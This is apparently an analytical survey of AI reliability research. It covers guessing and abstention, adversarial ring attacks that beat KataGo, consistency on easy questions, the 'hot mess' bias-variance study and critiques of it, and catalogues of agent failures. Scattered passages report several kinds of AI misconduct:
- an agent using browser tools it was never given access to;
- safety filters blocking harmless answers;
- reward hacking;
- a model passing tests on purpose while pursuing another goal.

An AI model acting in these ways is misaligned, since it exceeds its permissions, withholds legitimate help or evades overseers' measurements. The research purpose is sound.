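This is positive only when p is above one half, so the model does better to abstain whenever its answer is more likely wrong than right. Developers can raise or lower that threshold by changing the penalty. A high threshold makes the model withhold some answers that would have been correct. At the extreme, a model that never answered would have a guessing rate of zero but no correct answers.

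Greater knowledge can make a model's guessing less noticeable even if the model remains just as likely to guess when it lacks an answer. A model that has learned the answers to 50 out of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 30 wrong answers. If its successor has learned 80 and guesses at the same rate, it gives about 12. Reward hacking rates also differ widely among leading models and seem to depend on training in a similar way.

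### Go programs and the repairs that failed

Other weaknesses have persisted despite large gains in skill and deliberate attempts to fix them. Image classifiers have long been vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the program gives a wrong label. Go is a useful test of whether such attacks work only because the programs are not very good yet, since the best Go programs are far stronger than any human.

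In Go, players capture a group of stones by surrounding it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that learned to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by playing against a fixed copy of it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, but otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers learned the technique and used it to defeat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

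Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already made the first by adding positions from the attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds, in which an attacker looked for new tricks and KataGo learned to resist them. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each. The table gives the number of positions the defending program examined before each move. KataGo needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level.

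| Repair | Positions examined | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did help. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had already faced, and one of the new attackers won just 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* reports that another attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version dropped from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. But new attackers could be trained with far less computation than the defender; the one that won 81% of its games took less than 5% as much.

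Most of the successful attacks still used a ring, with small differences in its size or in the stones inside it. A person who has learned to stop one version can stop the others with little extra effort, but KataGo's training on one version carried over poorly to the next. The 91% attack was a new kind that tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no benefit. Nearly all the later attacks would have fit an existing class in a catalogue of Go failures, but training on the recorded attacks did not protect KataGo against others in the same class. Tseng and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the cause is self-play, or training a program against itself, because the program then only meets opponents with its own blind spots.

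The weakness may well persist today, even in programs strong enough to give the world's best player a head start and win a game. In July 2026 KataGo gave Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone head start and won the first of three games, as 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports. Shin won the series, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. In August the former world champion Ke Jie said during a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing in a deliberately clumsy and confusing way, even after giving the program nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is not a controlled test, but it fits the earlier results.

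### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Language models have a milder version of this problem without any attacker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their chance of getting a whole group right, with four tries at each variant, averaged only 86%.

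Some drop is unavoidable. If a model was right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in 61% of cases (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. About half of the shortfall across all 18 models came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

The questions also make models look worse than ordinary easy questions would, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual volunteers, who weren't asked to repeat questions, were right 91% of the time on the original versions of the questions in the final set. The best models may therefore make fewer mistakes than a typical person on this test. People did worst on logic and arithmetic, while models did worst on images, which accounted for 73% of their wrong answers.

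More capable models are generally more consistent. The chance of getting a whole group right ranged from 19% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, to 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and it rose from 50% to 74% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. But GPT-6.2 Astra also had the highest of the guessing rates above, so the most dependable model on easy questions can still guess on hard ones. Some differences reflect policy rather than ability. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 percentage points because safety filters blocked its answers to harmless questions.

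Extra reasoning reduced errors in arithmetic and logic much more than errors in vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. An earlier test, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), found a much wider gap between models and people on tasks that require looking carefully around a picture, such as counting tangled loops. The best of six models answered 10.6% of its 85 questions correctly, while three people averaged 96.1%. Those models came out before most of those Kelly and colleagues tested, so the gap may have narrowed since.

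At least one weakness from the 2022 contest, the one Memo Trap tested for, was still present in late 2026. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the usual answer to a well-known riddle after someone had changed its key condition. Scale has made this failure uncommon, but a user who changes one detail of a famous problem still has reason to check the answer.

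## Whether errors become more systematic or more erratic

Two models can be wrong equally often and still need different safeguards. If a model gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, one test can reveal the error, but asking again won't correct it. If a model makes errors at random, comparing several attempts removes most of them, but testers can easily miss a rare one. A failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 test runs.

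Whether errors are systematic or erratic matters more when models act on their own. A capable agent that consistently pursues a wrong goal applies all its skill to that goal, and a thousand copies of it would pursue the same one. An erratic agent is more likely to cause accidents, which may be serious but don't serve a common goal. Developers who expect systematic errors should concentrate on what their training rewards, while those who expect erratic errors should invest in backups, limits on what an agent can do, and ways to undo its actions.

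### The "hot mess" hypothesis

Many arguments that a superintelligent AI would be catastrophic assume that it would pursue one goal consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this assumption in an essay. He observed that people seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans. He proposed that agents generally become less coherent as they become more intelligent, and called this the hot mess theory.

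To test it, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, institutions and machine learning models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal would explain the entity's behaviour. Nobody ranked both, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, whether they were living creatures, organisations or machine learning models.

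Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and it measures opinions rather than behaviour. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have been judging different things. He also suggested that people may see less coherence in clever creatures because those creatures' actions are harder to understand, in which case a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so.

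Even if the hot mess theory is right, a more capable agent can be more dangerous despite being less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggested measuring an agent's effectiveness by multiplying its total capability by the fraction that it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent is still five times as effective. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub argued that asking how much a system influences its environment is more useful than asking how coherent it is.

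### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors. They asked models the same questions many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. An error incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value near 1 means nearly all its error comes from inconsistency.

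Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with two options each. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the target is always 1. Model A always gets the same 80 questions right and the same 20 wrong. Model B gets every question right on 80% of its attempts. Its average on each question is 0.8, which gives

bias² = (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04

variance = 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

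| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Bias² (average over questions) | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance (average over questions) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over five attempts | 80% | 94% |

An ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish these models, but voting fixes most of B's errors and none of A's. Hägele and colleagues confirmed part of this on a real model, OpenAI's o4-mini. When they averaged several of its answers to each question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for agents, which can't undo an action and try again.

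Their main results use a version of the formula based on Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared distance. Both versions gave the same overall pattern.

### Longer reasoning

The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects; and SWE-Bench, in which an agent repairs real software. Hägele and colleagues also asked models about safety matters, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question or software task. On one safety question, chosen as an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

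Across all these tasks and models, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions could explain this, since models reason for longer on them. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. On GPQA, the two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. Splitting SWE-Bench runs by number of actions gave a similar result.

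Deliberately giving the models a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore probably doesn't make errors erratic by itself. A model may reason longer on attempts where it is already unsure, and that uncertainty may also make its answers vary.

### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the comparison reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, but the mix of systematic and erratic errors changed differently from group to group.

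| Task | Models | Error incoherence in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, easier questions | Qwen3, Gemma 3 | Lower |
| MMLU, hardest questions | Qwen3, Gemma 3 | Higher |
| MMLU, hardest questions | Llama 3 | Not higher |
| GPQA, hardest questions | Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 | Mostly higher |
| Multiple-choice questions about survival instinct | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Higher in Opus 4 |
| Imitating an optimiser | Small models trained for the study | Higher |

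The increases for language models are weak evidence of a general trend because the Gemma 3 comparison has only four sizes and the Claude comparison has two. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than size did.

A higher value also doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic overall. If a model gets a two-option question right in a fraction p of its attempts, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so

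error incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

When a model improves from 50% to 99% accuracy on this question, its error incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.99, while its variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.01. Its few remaining mistakes are nearly all inconsistent because it is usually right. Across a whole test, error incoherence can fall instead if improvement removes the occasional slips and leaves only the questions that the model always gets wrong. This may be what happened on the easier questions.

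### Models that imitate an optimiser

The clearest increase with size came from an artificial task in which a model learns to act like an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the best value of some quantity. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether such a model first learns the right target or first learns to pursue a target reliably.

The researchers used a bowl-shaped function of four variables, which curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. A simple program started from 20,000 random points and took small steps downhill. The researchers then trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 47,000 to 5 million weights to predict each step from the current position. They let each model take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points and measured how far it ended from the bottom.

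Larger models followed the correct path for longer and ended closer to the bottom. As models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so error incoherence rose. Small models strayed from the path and stopped making progress, which kept their variance low. The researchers concluded that the models learned the correct objective before they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

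This experiment is very different from testing an agent with a wrong goal, because the training data contained only the correct goal. The models also always output their most probable next symbol, so repeating a run from the same starting point would give the same result. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points, whereas in the language model tests it came from repeated attempts at the same question.

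### The dispute over "incoherence"

The study first called its measure "incoherence", a word that the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses. RobertM (2026) sharply criticized this choice in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't reason or act effectively. By the study's definition, a broken model that gives one answer to every question is perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and an even smaller bias is almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever fails.

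In reply to RobertM, one of the study's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The team revised its blog post, which now refers to "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

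RobertM also objected that the abstract emphasised settings in which larger models were more incoherent, when by his reading coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. (He first wrote "almost every experiment" but softened this after a commenter challenged it.) Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three kinds of evidence about intelligence showed a clear increase in incoherence, and that only the tests of language models were mixed. Since the other two are his 2023 survey and the artificial optimiser task, RobertM's description is closer for anyone interested in language models, although he was too quick to dismiss the Qwen3 increases as noise.

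They also disagreed about how developers' efforts will affect coherence. RobertM pointed out that AI companies are trying hard to build systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods, which requires coherence in the ordinary sense. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this work reduces total error but doesn't particularly shift the balance between bias and variance. Both can be right, because a system can become far better at long tasks while most of its remaining failures are erratic.

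RobertM's objection to the optimiser experiment is harder to answer. A small model misses the bottom of the bowl because it lacks the ability to reach it, not because it has a different goal. Bias includes every consistent error, such as a false belief about chemistry, and most of these don't come from a wrong goal. A fall in bias is therefore not evidence that wrong goals are becoming less common.

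### What could cause the inconsistency

Another critic accepted that longer reasoning goes with more incoherent errors but argued that the experiments don't show why. Some questions may have one answer that a short argument can support and several wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible. Longer attempts would then end in a wider range of answers, even among attempts at the same question. This pattern would come from the structure of the questions and would be little evidence about the models. The study doesn't rule this out, and the small effect of larger reasoning budgets is another reason not to treat length as the cause.

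A third critic argued that the measure combines several kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier. It may never look for information it needs, even though one question to the user would supply it. Or it may have all the relevant information and still choose badly because its training gave it poor or conflicting priorities.

The critic proposed a way to separate these cases. Researchers would take the failed runs and repeat the important information just before the decision. If the agent then behaves well, it had lost track of that information. Next, they would prompt the agent to ask for more information before any risky step, and attribute the remaining failures to bad priorities. The critic expected lost information to explain most of the incoherence but didn't run the test. Error incoherence alone doesn't show which cause to fix.

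Inconsistency is sometimes desirable. A good rock-paper-scissors player varies her moves on purpose, and a writer may want a model to produce a different story each time. This limits how well the measure applies to open-ended work, but it doesn't undermine results on questions with one right answer.

### Repeated runs of newer agents

Later studies of agents also have mixed results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years, running each task five times. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², which is 1 whether a model always succeeds or always fails, so some of the small models' consistency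 may be consistent failure.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, found that agents were much more reliable with a stronger model. They asked two types of agent to find the component responsible for a web service's failure in each of 90 cases. They ran each type three times with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. The share of cases solved in some runs but not in others was 32% to 36% with Luna and 7% to 8% with Sol.

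By a rough estimate from their figures, Luna's answers were wrong about 31% of the time, and about half of those errors came from cases it missed in all three runs. Sol's answers were wrong 13% to 16% of the time, and roughly 60% to 85% of those errors came from cases it missed in every run. A larger share of the stronger model's errors was therefore persistent, although an agent that misses a case three times may give three different wrong answers.

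Models differ in how consistent their results are between runs, for reasons other than capability. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on the same 50 tasks, the share of tasks whose result changed between runs ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another.

Consistency is also an unreliable sign that an answer is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by four models. Agents that took nearly the same actions each time were right on 82% to 87% of tasks, compared with 41% to 65% for agents whose actions varied most. But among 61 cases of consistent behaviour on hard tasks, the graders marked 52 wrong. Around 30% of those were grading mistakes, which leaves about 36 real errors.

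### Expecting both kinds of failure

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of future AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. Part of their argument is that stronger models will take on longer tasks, where errors have been more erratic. This is plausible for work at the limit of a model's ability, but a stronger model may need fewer steps for the same job. In Bi's study, one type of agent made about 20 model calls per case with Luna and 9 with Sol. Whether errors become more erratic will depend partly on whether users give models harder work as fast as the models improve.

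The forecast doesn't apply to goals that developers train for by mistake. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people wanted. More capability can reduce the first, but it can't correct a badly chosen objective. Suppose a faulty objective contributes 0.04 to a model's error and variance contributes 0.16, so error incoherence is 0.8. If a better model cuts the variance to 0.01 and the objective stays the same, error incoherence falls to 0.2. The better model fails less often, but most of its remaining error comes from consistently pursuing the wrong objective. Reward hacking is an example, and the researchers conclude that it deserves relatively more attention.

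The study also can't rule out a model that behaves well in tests and pursues another goal elsewhere. Sohl-Dickstein argued that such a model would show high bias because it would consistently cause an unwanted outcome. That is true only if the measurements include the situations where the model misbehaves. In tests that it passes on purpose, its other goal adds nothing to the measured bias or variance.

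## Catalogues of failures in language-model agents

An agent can fail even when its model reasons well, because the ordinary software that passes information to and from the model can fail too. Since 2025 researchers have catalogued these failures, mostly from agent logs and developers' reports. The catalogues differ on which failures are common.

### What an agent adds to a model

Developers call the software around the model a harness. It assembles a prompt from the instructions, the task and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or edit a file. A part of the harness called the parser works out which it is. If the reply is a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer prompt back. This loop continues until the model gives a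 final answer or the harness reaches a limit. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness also needs some form of memory, such as a summary that replaces older messages.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 much-discussed GitHub reports about two programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. In 255 of the reports (8.4%), the failure depended on both a particular reply from the model and how the harness handled it. The table gives an example for each part of an agent.

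| Part | Project | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Codex | A helper agent received a copy of its parent's conversation, took the parent's job as its own and tried to start more helpers |
| Parser | LangChain | The model offered help in plain conversation instead of filling in the labelled fields the parser needed, and the program stopped |
| Memory | Codex | An automatic summary left out edits to several files, so the agent made a new plan as if it had just started |
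| Tools | Gemini-CLI | The command line mistook part of a text for a command and dropped it |
| Loop | Gemini-CLI | The agent tried to replace text that did not match the file, read the file again and repeated the mistake until it reached a limit |

Silent errors were the most common symptom (108 cases), followed by crashes (71). One Codex agent reported opening a browser's developer tools and inspecting a network request, although the user had never given it access to those tools.

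The symptom often depends on the harness more than on the model's mistake. When a model gave a tool an unsuitable argument, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, and CrewAI displayed a raw error message in 5 of 7. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model to retry, and in 13 of 29 cases the agent got stuck repeating itself. Switching harnesses could therefore replace crashes with endless retries, even if the model stayed the same.

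It is also often unclear which part needs repair. Of the 67 bugs in which a model ignored an instruction, developers changed the harness in 11 cases and blamed the model in 22. One user complained that Codex had overwritten changes to a file and suggested that the harness check the file's version first. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem had to be solved in the model.

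### How groups of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a catalogue of 14 types of failure in systems where several agents share a task. For example, one agent might write a program and another check it. The researchers developed the types by reading 150 traces, which are full logs of the agents' messages and actions, and then applied them to 1,642 traces from seven systems. Many later catalogues include a comparison with MAST.

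| Group of failures | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against their own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

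The experts who labelled traces reached a kappa of 0.88, but on only 15 traces. On systems they had not used to develop the taxonomy, their kappa was 0.79. A language model labelled the full set of 1,642 traces because reading them all by hand would have taken too long. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.77. Cemri and colleagues don't claim that the 14 failure types are exhaustive.

Some caution is needed with shares of failure types that depend on a model's labels. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models given the same outputs and definitions can disagree about the detailed type of failure. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) planted errors of ten types in successful runs and asked models which type had caused each failure. The best model, GPT-5.1, was right 18.15% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common types. MAST's labeller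 had the easier task of noting which types occur in a trace, rather than picking out the decisive error, and newer models may do better at both.

A run may also contain a failure on the list and still succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs by three newer models. With Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps, the most common failure type in MAST, appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so they hardly distinguish the two. Incorrect checking was a much better indicator, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Bi and Gao's group also observed that stronger agents often repair their own early mistakes. A later generation of agents could therefore make the same mistake as often as an earlier one but fail fewer tasks because of it.

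### The bugs developers report

Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, studied bugs in programs that use agents. They followed the method of the 2019 study of deep learning bugs, which was led by a different Islam. They examined 4,341 posts and pieces of code and kept 1,268 bugs, about three quarters of them from Stack Overflow and the rest from GitHub and Hugging Face's forums.

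| Type of bug | Stack Overflow | GitHub | Called unique to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 22.6% | 30.2% | No |
| API or library | 18.8% | 16.7% | No |
| Configuration | 18.1% | 16.7% | No |
| Arguments | 11.2% | 6.0% | No |
| Prompting | 6.3% | 5.6% | No |
| Model | 5.9% | 2.3% | Yes |
| Reference | 5.4% | 6.0% | Yes |
| Parsing | 3.6% | 0.5% | Yes |
| Resource limits | 3.6% | 4.2% | Yes |
| Initialisation | 2.6% | 10.7% | No |
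| Availability | 1.8% | 0.9% | Yes |

Logic bugs, such as a missing or wrongly written step, are the most common type on both Stack Overflow and GitHub, as they might be in any program. Crashes are the most common effect, at 60.6% on Stack Overflow and 47.0% on GitHub.

The five types of bug that Islam and colleagues call unique to agents account for 20.3% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 13.9% of the GitHub bugs. Parsing bugs occur when the model's output isn't in the format the parser requires. Model bugs occur when a model is used for something it can't do, such as when a chat model is asked for a picture. Availability bugs occur when a model or service is offline or not yet released.

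The other two types have precedents in earlier systems, despite the label. Reference bugs, in which a program tries to load a library module that has moved or disappeared, resemble the version problems of early TensorFlow programs. Resource limits include running out of memory, which was already the most common failure on Microsoft's Philly cluster. Without these two types, the unique share falls to 11.3% on Stack Overflow and 3.7% on GitHub.

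On the other hand, nobody in 2019 had a class for prompting bugs, which also occur in language-model programs that aren't agents. Counting them as new brings the total to 17.6% of the agent bugs on Stack Overflow and 9.3% of those on GitHub. By this rough calculation, the older catalogues and a list of ordinary software bugs would have covered the other 82% and 91%.

Much of that coverage comes from broad classes such as logic and configuration. The same reader would have been badly wrong about the relative sizes of the classes. Training was the largest class in the 2019 taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues, but most people who build agents use a model that someone else has trained.

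### Comparing agents with older systems

Islam and colleagues compare bugs in agents with bugs in deep learning systems, using figures from earlier studies. By their figures, badly formatted data causes 2.2% of the bugs in agents, compared with 25% in the older systems, and they attribute the difference to agent developers seldom preparing data for training. API bugs make up similar shares, at 16% in deep learning programs built with PyTorch and 16.7% to 18.8% in agents. The explanation for the difference in data-format bugs is plausible, but the 25% and 2.2% figures come from studies with different methods of collecting and labelling bugs.

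The 2.2% is the sum of two root causes on Stack Overflow: data that reaches the model in the wrong form (1.3%) and model output in the wrong form (0.9%). The GitHub total is 1.0%. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied 385 faults from 40 agent projects and attributed a much larger share, 28.0%, to data schema mismatches, in which one part of the system passes data in a form that another part can't use.

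Definitions explain some of the gap. When a developer passes plain text to a function that needs a structured record, Islam and colleagues classify the bug as an invalid argument, a form of API misuse. Invalid arguments caused 9.7% of their Stack Overflow bugs. Counting all of them as data-format faults would raise the share of data-format faults from 2.2% to 11.9%.

The samples also differ. Shah and colleagues took 234 of their 385 faults from frameworks, the toolkits for building agents, while Islam's group excluded the frameworks' own repositories to focus on agents. Much framework code passes data between components, so mismatches there are unsurprising.

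The source of the 25% further weakens the comparison. Islam's group cites the figure from an earlier paper by Shah, Rahman and Khomh, who also worked on the study that found 28.0%. Comparing these researchers' own two figures would suggest that data faults are slightly more common in agents, but that conclusion is no safer, because the two papers may also define data faults differently.

A simple check is to compare the difference between two generations of systems with the differences among samples of one generation.

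| Share of bugs | Deep learning programs | Agents, lowest sample | Agents, highest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-format faults | 25% | 1.0% (Islam, GitHub) | 28.0% (Shah) |
| API bugs | 16% | 16.7% (Islam, GitHub) | 18.8% (Islam, Stack Overflow) |
| Crashes | About 66% | 2% (Chen, Codex) | 79% (Chen, LangChain) |

The samples of agent bugs differ from one another by more than the supposed fall in data faults, so sampling and definitions could explain the entire fall. The same applies to any claim about crashes, although Chen's figures include only bugs that depend on the model's reply. The API figures look steadier, but both agent figures come from one group using one set of labels. The match at around 16% may be luck, because the share of bugs caused by library changes differed greatly between two sources in the 2019 study.

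These studies are more useful for showing which classes recur. Conflicts between library versions had already troubled TensorFlow users and people training models on many GPUs. In agents, Islam and colleagues trace 61.88% of API bugs to unmet requirements such as incompatible versions, and Shah and colleagues rank dependency drift second among root causes, at 21.9%. LlamaIndex, a popular library for agents, had over 140 releases in 2024. The usual precaution, pinning each library to a version known to work, still applies. An engineer in 2018 could have predicted this class of failure and prepared the right remedy, but could not have estimated its share.

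### Failures in papers and on GitHub

Li and colleagues compared two sources directly, labelling 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub. The GitHub failures came from 467 issues and proposed code changes in 229 projects. They derived their first classes from the papers, then applied them to the GitHub records and added a type only when several records showed the same new mechanism. The resulting taxonomy has 65 types.

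Each record also has labels for the stage of work, the ability involved, and whether the agent, outside conditions or both caused the failure. A second person labelled 150 of the GitHub records and 80 of the records from papers without seeing the first set of labels. Agreement on the type of failure, measured by kappa, was 0.65 for the GitHub records and 0.72 for those from papers. That is respectable for such a detailed scheme, but two careful people would still label many records differently.

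| Failure | Share in papers | Share on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tool or API breaks down | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Badly formatted input | 0% | 5.4% |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Faulty plan | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Any failure while carrying out the work | 30.7% | 77.3% |

A few busy projects don't explain the 46.6-percentage-point gap in the last row. It stayed between 43 and 47 points when Li and colleagues excluded the ten largest projects, limited how many records each project could contribute, or merged repeated mentions. It was also about the same when they compared GitHub with only the 22 papers that were empirical studies of language-model agents.

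These checks can't show whether the failures themselves differ or only how visible they are, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Visibility probably matters a great deal. A broken API produces an error message that a user can paste into a report, while a faulty plan may be apparent only to someone who reads the whole log. Researchers who study planning look for faulty plans. Written reports and interviews about deep learning differed similarly. A company that wanted to know how often outside tools would break its agents could get a figure nine times higher from GitHub than from the literature, and neither figure would be an estimate for its own product.

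The labels for responsibility may be more useful to an engineer. The largest cluster in the GitHub records contains 771 failures that occurred while an agent was acting on something outside itself. Outside conditions caused 61% of these failures and the agent caused the other 39%, although both kinds can look like the same failed tool call. Li and colleagues inspected 50 records from the cluster and found a visible repair in 17. In all ten cases with an outside cause, the repair was outside the agent. In four of the seven cases the agent caused, developers changed the agent. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that knowing the cause of a failure helps engineers find where to repair it.

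### Testing the catalogue on later failures

Li and colleagues tested their frozen taxonomy on later studies by repeating their literature search, with the same criteria, for July 2025 to 24 September 2026. Twelve new studies qualified, and 68 of the 69 failures they described fitted an existing type. The exception involved "context collapse", which the group considers a possible new narrow type within the existing structure.

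With only 69 records, chance could have moved the result by several points. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a percentage:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed coverage (68/69), n is the number of records (69) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 92% to 99.7%.

The formula assumes that the records are independent, but they came from 12 papers, an average of almost six each, and failures in the same paper tend to be alike. A common correction divides the number of records by

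1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of records per paper and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With an invented ρ of 0.2, the 69 records are worth about 35 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 88% and 99.8%. Counting whole papers is stricter. Eleven of the 12 contained nothing new, so the percentage of papers without a new type of failure could be anywhere from about 65% to 99%.

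Li and colleagues used the same databases and search terms as before, so even the wider intervals apply only to papers found that way. Later papers may also describe failures in language borrowed from earlier ones. The team did not repeat the GitHub search, so the hold-out doesn't test the source that supplied three quarters of its records.

The catalogue's 65 types include general labels for vague records. One of these, for failures caused by outside conditions, applies to 77 GitHub records and is the third most common type in that source. A new kind of outage with a brief description could be given this label and counted as covered by the catalogue.

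A record can also count as covered when its label is wrong. Two coders could agree that a record fits the catalogue but assign it different types, and the kappa of 0.72 suggests that this happens fairly often with papers.

A failure catalogue looks complete sooner when its classes are broad. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into six broad classes, which divide into 11 narrower classes and then 26 detailed labels. The researchers drew random samples of these runs to see how many classes each sample would reveal. Fifty runs were enough to find all the broad and narrower classes, but on average they revealed only 80.8% of the detailed labels, or about 21 of the 26. Even samples of 2,000 runs occasionally missed a detailed label.

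### Old classes and new settings

MAST did far worse on Li's records. When Li's 65 types were matched to MAST's 14, 63% of the records from GitHub and 67% of those from papers had types with no counterpart in MAST. All 14 MAST types had at least one counterpart in Li's catalogue.

The exact percentage is uncertain. The group also read 50 of the GitHub records individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them (78%), whereas matching by type had given 33 of the same 50 (66%). The two methods agreed on 36 records (72%), compared with about 59% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.32. Deciding whether a failure fits a catalogue is evidently hard to do consistently, so the 98.6% from the hold-out is also less certain than the interval implies.

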